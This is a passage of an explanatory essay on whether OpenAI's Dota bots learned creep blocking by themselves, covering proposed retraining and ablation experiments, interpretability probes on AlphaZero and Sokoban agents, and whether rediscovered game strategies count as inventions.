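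A creep-block reward left in the later bots would be more damaging to OpenAI's claim. The team had written one in 2017, and it reused other parts of the 1v1 system in those bots, including the randomised health and speed. Berner and colleagues found old inputs from a restricted 1v1 game still in OpenAI Five, such as the time since the hero's team last saw the enemy courier. They thought these inputs were probably unnecessary but had not tested removing them.

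If the creep-block reward had also remained active by mistake, the 2v2 model would have learned to block for the same reason as its predecessor. OpenAI did overlook a mistake of this kind when its bots trained for a time with an accidental penalty for reaching level 25. But there is no direct evidence that the creep-block reward was left on. The team had used it to train a separate model, so the code for training full games may never have contained it.

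The model could also have inherited the behaviour through its starting parameters. OpenAI often continued training an existing network after changing the game or the network's inputs, a practice it called surgery. It was already doing this in August 2017. After the loss to Pajkatt, the developers worked overnight to modify a partly trained 1v1 bot because they did not have two weeks to train a new one. Sidor recalled that updating the network took him about six hours.

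The 2v2 model might therefore have started from an older bot. But to inherit a creep block, it would probably have needed parameters from the creep-block model, because that model played the opening in place of the main 1v1 policy. The developer's surprise is also evidence against inheritance, since he would have had little reason to be surprised if he knew he had started with a network trained to block creeps. Inheritance remains possible, because OpenAI did not publish the starting parameters, but it requires more assumptions than the explanation that the model learned to block during the run.

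The remaining possibility is that the model was not really creep blocking. A hero who walks down a lane just ahead of its creeps will sometimes delay them by accident, and two heroes sharing a lane could do so more often. A developer who knew the manoeuvre might mistake a hero walking to its position for one deliberately blocking. One short clip cannot show how often the hero did this or whether the creeps arrived later than usual.

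Brockman's cloned bot made the right zigzags with no creeps behind it, which shows that movement can be misleading. OpenAI's developers had similar trouble interpreting other behaviour. In April 2019, a player asked why OpenAI Five sometimes left one creature alive in a neutral camp. These camps are away from the lanes, and new creatures appear in them at intervals, but only if the camp is empty. Leaving one creature alive could therefore be a deliberate tactic to stop the others from returning, or the bots could have failed to kill it. nadipity replied that it was unclear whether the bots understood how blocking a camp worked, and that the simplest answer was that they had not yet learned it.

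A better reason to trust the team's judgement about creep blocking is that OpenAI had already built a model that did it well by June 2018, so its developers knew what a good block looked like. Blocking is also hard to confuse with walking ahead of the creeps, because the hero repeatedly stops and side-steps as they try to get past. The 2v2 model probably learned some form of blocking, but how well and how consistently it blocked is unknown.

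Even clumsy movement could be an early stage of learned creep blocking. To establish that the model had learned to delay its creeps, OpenAI would have needed to show that the delay grew with training and exceeded the delay a hero causes just by walking to its lane.

### What the technical paper adds

Berner and colleagues write about OpenAI Five and do not mention creep blocking, the 2v2 model or the reward used for the 1v1 bot's block. They date the start of OpenAI Five's main training run to 30 June 2018, five days after OpenAI reported the 2v2 finding. Their paper therefore has no reward table or training history for the 2v2 model, the most relevant one here.

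The omission is at most weak evidence against the 2018 report, because a paper about training a five-hero system over ten months had little need to describe an unplanned result from a smaller system. Tang, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on both the 1v1 bot and OpenAI Five, so the omission was not due to ignorance of the history. But the omission means OpenAI never added the details missing from its original paragraph.

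The paper does not report whether OpenAI Five blocked creeps, but it rules out a script, a reward for blocking and copied human play. If OpenAI Five did block creeps, it must have learned to do so without any of these, although its inherited parameters would still need checking as a possible source.

Berner and colleagues trained Rerun, the second system that OpenAI trained in 2019, from scratch, so it could not have inherited any habits. They started in May, using the final version of the game and the training program, and after two months Rerun was beating the final OpenAI Five in more than 98% of games. A creep block by Rerun would be better evidence of emergence than the 2018 clip, because Rerun's rewards, scripts and starting point are all documented. But Berner and colleagues compared the two systems by how often they won, and did not describe how Rerun's heroes moved before the first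 creeps met.

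## Tests that tell the possible origins apart

If recordings of Rerun's games showed its heroes weaving in front of their creeps, we would know that Rerun blocked creeps, but not why. A script, a reward for blocking, and rewards for last hits or winning could all lead to the same movements, because only a narrow range of movements holds creeps back.

To tell the possible origins apart, researchers need the code, the training history or, best of all, the means to train the system again. Irregular movement isn't enough, since a programmer can add random variation to a script and a trained policy can move very regularly. Odd behaviour is sometimes a clue, as when Brockman's cloned bot zigzagged in an empty lane. That suggests copying, but a crude script might do the same.

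### Five tests, from weakest to strongest

The easiest test is an audit, in which researchers read the code that connects the policy to the game to see whether anything else can move the hero. They also read the reward function and check where the starting parameters came from. An audit can rule out a script almost completely, but it is less useful for explaining learned behaviour, because a full list of rewards does not show which of them led to creep blocking.

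Code is also easy to misread, as OpenAI's accidental penalty for reaching level 25 showed. It is therefore safer to run the program and log which component issues each movement order and how much reward the hero receives from each source during the first wave.

The audit has to cover the version in which the bots learned the behaviour, because an audit of the final version alone would miss a reward that was removed after a month. Berner and colleagues list 15 dated changes to OpenAI Five between August 2018 and April 2019, including the removal of what they call "cheating" observations. They omit changes they later reversed and minor ones, such as adjustments to reward weights and scripts.

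Researchers can find out when blocking appeared by loading each checkpoint saved during training, playing the same test games and measuring how long the hero delays its creeps. Blocking that was scripted, or inherited from the network's starting parameters, should be present from the first checkpoint. A policy with a creep-block reward should learn to block early, perhaps before it can take last hits, because the reward arrives immediately. If blocking is rewarded only through the last hits it makes possible, it should appear after the policy has learned to take them. The order is only suggestive, since many skills improve at the same time.

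Removing one component is a more direct test of cause, but the timing matters. If researchers switch off a suspected script during a match and the hero stops blocking, the script was responsible. Switching off a reward during a match has no effect, because a policy does not use rewards when it plays. The bot may keep blocking even after further training without the reward, because self-play can preserve the behaviour. To find out whether the reward was necessary, researchers have to remove it before training starts.

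Researchers then have to retrain from random parameters, which also rules out inheritance. Chance affects what a policy learns, so they repeat the training with several seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. Berner and colleagues found that four small runs with identical settings typically differed by about 2 TrueSkill points.

Policies of similar strength can also learn to prefer different moves. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared how four training runs of DeepMind's self-play chess program replied to the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening. Two runs gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%. The other two gave it less than 8% and usually moved a pawn instead. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so neither pair had learned the opening badly. Similarly, one Dota policy might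 learn to block creeps while another learns a different way to gain a similar advantage.

The strongest test is to retrain the policy in a game where creeps can walk through heroes, which makes blocking useless. If the policy learns to block because blocking helps, it should not learn to block in this game. If the hero still weaves in front of its creeps, something else must cause the behaviour, such as a script, a reward for standing there or imitation of human players.

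### An experiment on creep blocking

The experiment needs a measure of blocking that does not depend on a viewer's judgement. Researchers could mark the point in the middle lane where undisturbed waves meet, and time how long the first wave takes to reach it in three kinds of test game:

- the hero stays in the base (time B);
- a simple script walks the hero straight to the lane (time W);
- the policy controls the hero (time P).

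The delay due to blocking is

d = P − W

Comparing P with B would overstate the delay caused by blocking, because a hero can get in its creeps' way just by walking ahead of them. Suppose B is 30 seconds, W is 30.5 and P is 34.5. The hero has delayed the wave by 4.5 seconds, but only 4 of them are due to blocking.

The test games should leave out the enemy's first wave. Otherwise, that wave would walk past the usual meeting point and stop the delayed creeps before they reached it. Teams can see only the area near their own units and buildings, so removing the wave would change the policy's observations little until the waves were due to meet.

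Researchers would train several policies from random parameters in each of four setups, with the creep-block reward present or absent and collision between heroes and their own creeps on or off. They would switch collision off only until the first waves meet, so that the rest of the game stays the same. The scripts, other rewards and training data would match those of the system they are investigating. Every policy would then take the same test with collision on.

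Without OpenAI's formula for the creep-block reward, the researchers would have to choose their own. Rewarding a policy for staying directly in front of the leading creep would be better than rewarding it for seconds of delay, because a policy can still stand there with collision off, when it can't delay the creeps. If policies learn to stand there even when it doesn't delay the creeps, the researchers will know that their test can detect pointless blocking.

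The table shows the average delay, in seconds, expected under each origin. The numbers are illustrative, so the pattern across each row matters more than the exact values.

| Origin of the block | No creep-block reward, collision on | Creep-block reward, collision on | No creep-block reward, collision off | Creep-block reward, collision off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A script moves the hero | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
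| The policy imitates human games | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| The policy needs a creep-block reward | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Other rewards and self-play are enough | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

The policies trained without the creep-block reward are the most informative. If other rewards and self-play are enough to produce blocking, these policies delay the wave by 4 seconds when trained with collision on and by 0 when trained with it off. That difference shows that they learned to block because blocking worked. A script produces no difference, because it moves the hero in the same way under all four conditions. If blocking requires the creep-block reward, there is also no difference, because none of these policies blocks.

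The new runs start from random parameters, so they would lose any creep blocking that the original system had inherited from an older network. Their results could then match the row for policies that need a creep-block reward, and researchers would have to check the original system's starting parameters separately.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test games. A thousand games would measure one policy's delay very precisely but would still be evidence from one run. With five runs for each combination, the experiment needs 20 runs. Berner and colleagues ran their smaller experiments for about a week each, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and did not have the resources to repeat every setting. Starting with the 1v1 game would take less compute.

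### What a null result would mean

If none of the policies trained without the creep-block reward learns to block, even with collision on, the policies trained with the reward help to explain why. If they block and win more often, blocking was useful but the other policies didn't learn it, and longer training might succeed. If they block but win no more often, blocking was probably worth too little in that version of the game. If they don't block either, something is wrong with the reward, the inputs or the length of training, and the experiment provides no evidence about emergence.

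A small number of runs also leaves room for bad luck. Let p be the share of all possible runs in which a policy would learn to block. If none of n runs does so, the largest p that is still plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a behaviour fails to emerge in all five of five runs, its chance of emerging in any one run could still be as high as 45%. That upper limit falls to 26% after ten failed runs and about 10% after thirty.

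If creep blocking did not emerge in the new runs, that would not refute OpenAI's report about the 2v2 model, because the runs might not match that model's unpublished settings. If it did emerge, the report would be more credible, but the 2v2 model could still have learned creep blocking in another way.

### Reading OpenAI Five's predictions

Retraining can identify the conditions that produce a behaviour, but not how the network carries it out. Researchers can examine the network's internal activity to find out whether the network tracks what a block depends on, such as the position of the leading creep, and whether its actions depend on that information.

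Berner and colleagues examined OpenAI Five because its intentions were hard to infer from its play. A hero hitting a tower might be taking part in a longer attack or just doing the most damage available in the next few seconds. Besides the predictor of each hero's final wealth, they trained others that took the policy's memory, a layer of 4,096 units, as input. One estimated whether each hero would soon help to destroy a particular enemy building. These predictors gave less weight to more distant events, with a horizon of two minutes, so their outputs are not literal probabilities.

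They then followed these predictions through the first game against OG. As two heroes attacked a tower in the bottom lane, their estimated chance of helping destroy it rose. Human players chased them away, and the estimates fell to zero. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later. In several other attacks, the estimates were high for all five heroes, and all five took part. Sometimes the estimates stayed low for one or two heroes, who were busy elsewhere.

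The policy's memory therefore contained information about what its heroes were likely to do next, but this does not show that the policy had a plan and followed it. A good commentator can also predict an attack from the heroes' positions without influencing them. Berner and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed the memory to see whether the heroes would act differently. As with the wealth predictor, training the building predictor left the rest of the network unchanged, so it did not teach the policy to attack towers.

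Researchers could train a similar predictor to estimate how long the first wave will be delayed. If its estimate rose before the hero reached the creeps, the policy's memory would contain information about the coming block. Researchers would still have to test whether the policy used that information.

### Finding behaviours without naming them first

A developer who knows what a creep block looks like may mistake a clumsy walk to the lane for one. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) used a method that reduces this risk. They trained agents at DeepMind to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. The agents saw only the screen image and had no human games to copy.

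To find recurring behaviours, the researchers cut games into two-second clips and described each moment with 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was visible or whether the agent was in a particular room. One program compressed the clips and another sorted them into 32 groups. People then looked for what the clips in each group had in common. In one group, agents waited in the opponents' base for the opponents' flag to reappear, a tactic that human players know well.

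The researchers could then count each behaviour at different stages of training, which lasted about 450,000 games:

- Waiting in the opponents' base appeared early.
- Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared.
- Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

They also compared different designs and found that only agents whose network had both a fast and a slow memory waited in the opponents' base. A network's structure can therefore affect whether a tactic emerges.

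The training program rewarded or penalised 13 events, including picking up a flag, tagging an opponent and letting the other team score. It did not directly reward waiting, following or defending. It adjusted the value of each event by copying the settings of more successful agents and occasionally changing them at random. By late in training, the penalty for letting opponents score had doubled, which may explain why agents defended more. The researchers could not have learned about the change from the groups of clips, and knew of it only because they had also recorded the rewards.

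Researchers could use the same method to count creep blocks across thousands of Dota games, but the description of each clip would have to include the creeps' positions. They would still choose which facts to include and interpret the groups, so the method reduces the influence of their expectations but doesn't remove it.

Jaderberg and colleagues also studied what the agents' networks represented, using probes, which are simple programs that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes covered 200 features, made up of 40 questions about the game, each asked about five moments in the past, present and future. For example, the probe for whether both flags were away from their bases scored 91%, where 50% is guessing. The score for an agent trained by ordinary self-play was 70%.

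### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used probes to follow what AlphaZero learned during training. They took chess concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. For most concepts, they trained each probe on about 100,000 positions from human games, which AlphaZero never trained on, and tested it on 30,000 others.

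A successful probe might be computing the concept itself instead of reading it from the network. The researchers therefore limited the probes to simple weighted sums and ran two controls. They trained one probe on the board position instead of the network's activity, and another to predict random numbers. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the board, so the network must have computed part of them.

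AlphaZero learned the rough value of the pieces between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and standard openings between about 25,000 and 60,000. Before seeing these measurements, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the study, assessed games between versions saved during training. He thought that AlphaZero misjudged the value of pieces at step 16,000 but judged it well by step 32,000. His assessment matches the probe results, which makes it more likely that the probes tracked something relevant to AlphaZero's play.

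A probe for a concept can succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies it. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation and cannot show that AlphaZero used a concept to choose moves. Creep blocking would pose the same problem. OpenAI Five's input included the game clock and the position of every visible creep, which together show roughly how late a wave is. A probe could recover the delay from a network that ignored it, so researchers would need to compare that probe with one that received only the raw input.

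These probes also find only what researchers look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for chess concepts in AlphaZero that did not start from a list supplied by people. The researchers checked that another AI could learn each concept, then worked with four leading grandmasters to see whether people could understand and apply them. A similar search might find a manoeuvre that players have not named, but creep blocking already has a name and is easier to probe for directly.

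### Changing a plan in Sokoban

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes as expected. Some of the clearest experiments involve Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets. The character cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had no built-in way to predict the results of its moves. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions looked like routes across the board.

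Each probe also identified a direction in the network's activity that corresponded to an answer, such as "never". The researchers added this direction to the activity for a chosen square:

g′ = g + w

Here g is the original activity, w is the direction from the probe and g′ is the altered activity. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They then altered its activity to represent the short route as unused and the start of the long route as the next step.

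The test used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box. After changes to the network's last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. For box routes, the gap was much smaller when the changes were made to the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%, and the results of the random changes varied widely. Even so, this is good evidence that the agent used these representations to choose its route.

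Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, made similar changes in difficult levels not designed for the experiment. Their results show that a probe can read a concept well even when changing that concept has little effect on the agent's actions. The F1 score, out of 100, measures how well a probe read the concept. The last column shows how often changing the concept changed the agent's action accordingly.

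| Concept | F1 score | Actions changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probes could read the agent's direction fairly well, but changing that information rarely affected what the agent did. The agent may still have used it, because the researchers altered only one square at a time and information elsewhere in the network may have conflicted with the change.

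Later work supports this caution. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found that individual parts of the network, called channels, directly represented future moves. Changing the channels for the agent's movement succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the best version of the earlier method. The success rate was still fairly low because these channels affect the agent's actions only when it is not pushing a box.

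They also erased what some channels had carried over from the previous step. Erasing this information from the 59 channels that represented routes reduced the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels reduced the share by only 10.5%. The number of channels does not explain the gap, because erasing it from 37 randomly chosen route channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. They found similar channels in four networks trained from other seeds, so the result was not peculiar to one run.

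Internal evidence can also explain behaviour that looks pointless to a viewer. The Sokoban agent sometimes walked in circles before making an important push. The 2024 study found that the route in its network changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, which suggests the agent was gaining time to improve its plan. When the researchers trained it with a small bonus for standing still, it spent more of this time standing and less of it walking, but the total time stayed the same.

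### What internal evidence cannot show

Researchers could adapt these methods to creep blocking. They might find the network activity that represents the leading creep slipping past on the left, add it when no creep is doing so, and count how often the hero steps left. If the hero does so more often, the policy is producing the block, because changing the policy's network would have no effect if a script were moving the hero.

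This experiment would not show whether the policy had learned to block from a creep-block reward. The policy has to track the same creeps and make the same corrections whether it learned to block for that reward or for the last hits that follow. Training changes the network's parameters, but the parameters do not show which reward caused the changes, and different rewards can lead to very similar policies.

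The value function, which estimates future reward, might help distinguish the two origins. If the model was rewarded for creep blocking, this estimate should tend to fall during the block, because the hero has less of that reward left to collect. If the benefit comes only from later last hits, the estimate should tend to rise as the wave falls further behind. But the estimate is a single total, which many other events can raise or lower. Researchers would need the 2v2 model's reward code and training logs to establish whether OpenAI rewarded it for blocking.

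## When a learned behaviour counts as an invention

Even if OpenAI published those logs, people could still disagree about whether the 2v2 model invented creep blocking, because "invented" can mean that the behaviour was new to the bot, that the developers had not thought of it, or that nobody had ever done it. Code and training records can support the first claim. Only the developers can report whether they had thought of the behaviour, and showing that nobody had ever done it requires a search through what people have already done.

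### Creep blocking as a rediscovery

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before, as when a child works out something that has been in textbooks for years. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if nobody has had it before, as far as anyone knows.

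Players already knew creep blocking well, so it could not have been H-creative (new in history) in any of OpenAI's bots. If OpenAI's account of the 2v2 model is complete, the model rediscovered creep blocking, so its block was new in the psychological sense, meaning new to the model itself. The case for the 1v1 bot is weaker because OpenAI had supplied the idea that blocking was worth doing, although the footwork may have been new to the network in the version trained without human replays.

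Being new to the system is an easy condition to meet, though, because a policy that starts from random parameters has never done anything, and even walking down a lane is new to it. Boden's other two conditions, value and surprise, are more demanding. Value is fairly easy to establish in a game, where researchers can measure whether a behaviour helps to win. Boden thought it much harder in art, where programs could produce endless variations but a person still had to pick out the good ones. Surprise depends on the observer. The block surprised the developer who had left the 2v2 model training, but a colleague with more faith in self-play might have expected it.

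Boden's categories do not cover behaviour that is new only to the developers. Such behaviour is mainly useful as evidence that it was not programmed in, because nobody can deliberately script or reward a manoeuvre they have never heard of. Novelty to the developers is a poor measure of inventiveness, since developers who know less about the game are easier to surprise.

### Whether a rediscovery is an invention

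If the 2v2 model used no human games, its training could have gone exactly the same way in a world where nobody had blocked a creep before 2018, and it would have been the first to do so. On this view, the model deserves the same credit whether or not people had done it earlier. Boden similarly wrote that a person with a bright idea is not necessarily less creative because someone else had it before.

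The model was probably not entirely independent of human experience. If its reward resembled OpenAI Five's, the developers chose which outcomes to reward, and the model learned on its own that creep blocking helped to achieve them.

Boden listed several common objections to calling any computer creative. One is that the creativity belongs to the programmer, which fits the 1v1 bot's creep block much better than the 2v2 model's. Others are that computers are not conscious and have no desires or values. Boden set these aside and asked only whether computers could produce ideas that appear creative. Objections about consciousness, desires and values apply equally to everything a bot does, so they cannot distinguish a discovery from a move its programmers supplied.

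Critics can also point to the amount of trial and error in OpenAI Five's training, but people invent by trial and error too. In a comment on Boden's essay, a reader called Mark contrasted brute-force creativity, which works through the possibilities until one succeeds, with the instinct of an experienced scientist or author, who considers only a few. OpenAI Five, with its 180 years of play a day, looks more like brute force. Mark's example of brute force was Edison's team, who tried one material after another for the filament of a light bulb, and most people would still say that they invented something.

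A better reason for caution is that "invent" normally implies being first, so a headline saying that a bot had invented creep blocking would mislead most readers. Saying that the 2v2 model "rediscovered" creep blocking credits it with finding the manoeuvre without suggesting that people learned it from a machine.

### Unusual play by OpenAI's bots

The 1v1 bot's habit of casting razes from out of its opponent's sight is the clearest case of a behaviour that was new to the developers, because it exploited a rule that OpenAI had not known about. But Valve's programmers had written that rule, and Sumail noticed what the bot was doing, which suggests that he already understood why it helped. The razes are therefore weak evidence of a tactic that no person had used.

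OpenAI Five's play in June 2018 was a clear case of rediscovery. It repeatedly gave up its own safe lane, the side lane that a team can defend more easily, to take control of the enemy's. This moved the fighting to where the opponents found it harder to defend. OpenAI acknowledged that professionals had developed this strategy in the previous few years and that it had become the prevailing tactic. The strategy was still hard to find. The commentator Blitz, a former professional, said he learned it only after eight years of play, when the professional team Liquid told him about it.

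Unlike current human players, the same bots also gave support heroes a lot of gold and experience early in the game. Supports help their teammates and usually get resources last. OpenAI thought this let the team's damage peak sooner, so the team could press an advantage and finish the game quickly.

The reward may partly explain this choice. In OpenAI's published reward table, a unit of gold is worth the same whichever hero collects it, so the policy had no built-in reason to follow the human custom. The games also had a restricted set of heroes and special rules, which may have made early gold more useful to supports than it is in professional matches. OpenAI published no experiment comparing the two ways of dividing gold.

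The word "current" also limits the claim, because play that departed from the style of 2018 could have been common in an earlier year. OpenAI could have checked this by measuring the supports' share of early gold in its collection of 5.8 million expert games, but it did not report doing so.

A claim that a strategy is completely new can easily be wrong. In August 2017, one of OpenAI's testers, a semi-professional, surprised Arteezy in a match with a strategy learned from the 1v1 bot. OpenAI did not describe the strategy. Arteezy said afterwards that it was uncommon, but that a player called Paparazi had once used it against him. If Arteezy had not remembered this, OpenAI might reasonably have thought that its bot was the first to play this way.

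| Behaviour | New to the system? | New to the developers? | New to everyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creep block, 1v1 bot | At most the footwork | No | No |
| Creep block, 2v2 model | Probably | No | No |
| Razes cast out of sight | Probably | Yes | Doubtful |
| Trading safe lanes | Probably | Not reported | No |
| Early gold for supports | Probably | Not reported | Not established |

A behaviour can also change how people play without being new to everyone. Dozens of professionals trained against the 1v1 bot in the months after its debut. According to Blitz, the bot's fast pace changed how people thought about 1v1 games, and everyone had to adapt to keep up.

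### Move 37

The best-known candidate for a machine's invention in a game is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, he says, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Lee said the move had changed his mind about the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

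Whether a system learned independently of people is a separate matter from whether its behaviour is new to them. AlphaGo studied expert human games before it began self-play, as AlphaStar later did, and still produced a move that experts did not expect. The 2v2 model apparently had no human games to study, but the manoeuvre it learned was one that every experienced player already knew.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. That makes the move rare, but it doesn't show that nobody had thought of it before. Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win his only game of the match, so by this measure he and the program were equally inventive.

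Whether a behaviour counts as new also depends on how closely it is described. Go has so many possible positions that the one before move 37 had almost certainly never occurred, so nearly any reply would have been new in a trivial sense. The commentators were impressed by the idea behind the move. Similarly, no two creep blocks consist of exactly the same steps, so a very detailed description would make every block an invention, while under a description as loose as "slowing something down", no block would count as one.

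### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, so it is a better place to look for ideas that people have not had. McGrath and colleagues found many familiar human concepts in its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for unfamiliar concepts and tested whether people could learn them.

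AlphaZero examines possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the line of play that it preferred with lines that it had considered and rejected, and searched for a direction in the network's activity that separated them. For each concept, they looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfied

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the network's activity t steps into the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is its activity at the same point in a rejected one. Keeping the total small makes most entries of v zero, so the concept involves as few parts of the network as possible. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

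This produced far too many candidates, and some of them applied to only one position. The researchers reduced the number in three ways:

- Late learning: they used only positions in which two strong versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move.
- Teachability: they took an earlier checkpoint that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They required this to help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
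- Novelty: they tried to reconstruct each concept from the network's activity during human games, and then from its activity during AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better match, which removed another 27.1% of those remaining.

Four grandmasters then took part. The acknowledgements in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 version of the study, list Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who later became world champion, among them. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts to them, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

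| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero's line put the bishop on g5 first, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This weakened the protection of Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen for long-term advantage. The same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn on h6. Schut and colleagues thought the novelty lay in how AlphaZero combined familiar ideas, since players already knew how to provoke such weaknesses. Combining familiar ideas is one of the three kinds of creativity that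 Boden described.

The study is good evidence that strong players can learn something from AlphaZero's choices, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The researchers acknowledge that the exercise may have encouraged the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive moves in general. A comparison group that studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped rule this out. The puzzles also varied in difficulty, although the researchers randomly split them between the two tests.

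The novelty filter used 17,184 positions from human games and an equal number from AlphaZero's, so a concept could pass even if a few people had used it in games outside the sample. The filter measures difference from typical grandmaster play, which is still more evidence of novelty than OpenAI offered for its bots' unusual strategies. The grandmasters also called some of the ideas "something new" and "not natural", which provides some independent support.

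### Strategies that the rules already allow

One could object that none of these moves was an invention, because the rules of a game determine every possible way to play it. On this view, AlphaGo's move 37 existed as soon as people settled the rules of Go, and AlphaGo's search merely found it. Creep blocking likewise became possible once the game had creeps that could not walk through heroes.

Human players also find their strategies among the possibilities that a game's rules allow. Lee's move 78 was one of these, and the first person to block a creep relied on collision code that someone else had written. If finding a strategy within fixed rules can never be invention, no player has ever invented one. The objection would also apply to much of the arts, since Boden describes sonnets and fugues, like chess, as structured spaces of possibilities.

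A strategy can exist in principle and still be hard to find. Chess has roughly 10⁴³ legal positions, so a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3 × 10²⁶ years to visit them all. Boden contrasts chess with noughts and crosses, in which people have already made every possible move countless times. Even a program that taught itself to play noughts and crosses perfectly cannot have found a new move.

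The objection is right that exploring a set of rules differs from changing it, and Boden considered changing the rules the deepest form of creativity. Hassabis applies a similar standard to AI. He calls AlphaGo's move 37 a glimpse of what is possible but writes that "true original invention will require something more", such as creating a game as deep and elegant as Go. None of the Dota bots did anything comparable.

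The line between exploring within rules and changing them is less sharp than it seems. Alan Bundy, who also commented on Boden's essay, gave the example of rugby, where players look for new tactics within the rules and the governing body changes the rules to make the game safer or more attractive. Bundy argued that the governing body is exploring too, but in a larger space of possible rules. Hassabis's standard is reasonable for creativity in general, but it is too strict for judging play, because Lee's best move would also fail it.

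### Language models that may have read the strategy

Bots built on language models may also learn a behaviour from written descriptions of it. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, these models learn to predict enormous amounts of text, which may include guides to the game they later play. A language model that started blocking creeps in Dota could be applying a guide from its pretraining text, even if nobody rewarded the manoeuvre or showed the model a recorded game.

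In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used self-play to further train pretrained language models on three small games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, and its reward depended only on the result. In the main example, self-play raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model instead raised the score only to 39.7%.

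When Liu and colleagues trained the model against a fixed opponent, it learned to beat that opponent but improved less on the reasoning tests than it did through self-play. Self-play therefore provided a benefit that neither imitation nor a fixed opponent did.

The researchers go further and describe self-play as discovering ways of reasoning. For example, late in training the model calculated expected value, which weighs each outcome by its probability, in 78% of its games. But many textbooks and websites explain expected value, so it was probably covered in the model's pretraining data. Self-play may have trained the model to use a familiar method more often.

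Across six games, three of which it had not trained on, the self-play model won an average of 59.5% of its matches against a fixed opponent, up from 18.7% before training. A standard version of the model, tuned to follow instructions, won 57.6%. Before self-play, the original model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe than a player choosing at random, which suggests that it had trouble making valid moves. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to use knowledge the model already had. Liu and colleagues did not test how much the models already knew about each game.

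Researchers can try to control for prior exposure by disguising a game. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) had language models play a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. In a harder version, they added 5 to every number. The table compares three of the models' results on ordinary tic-tac-toe and this harder version.

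| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Best moves, disguised game | Reasoning summaries that named tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|
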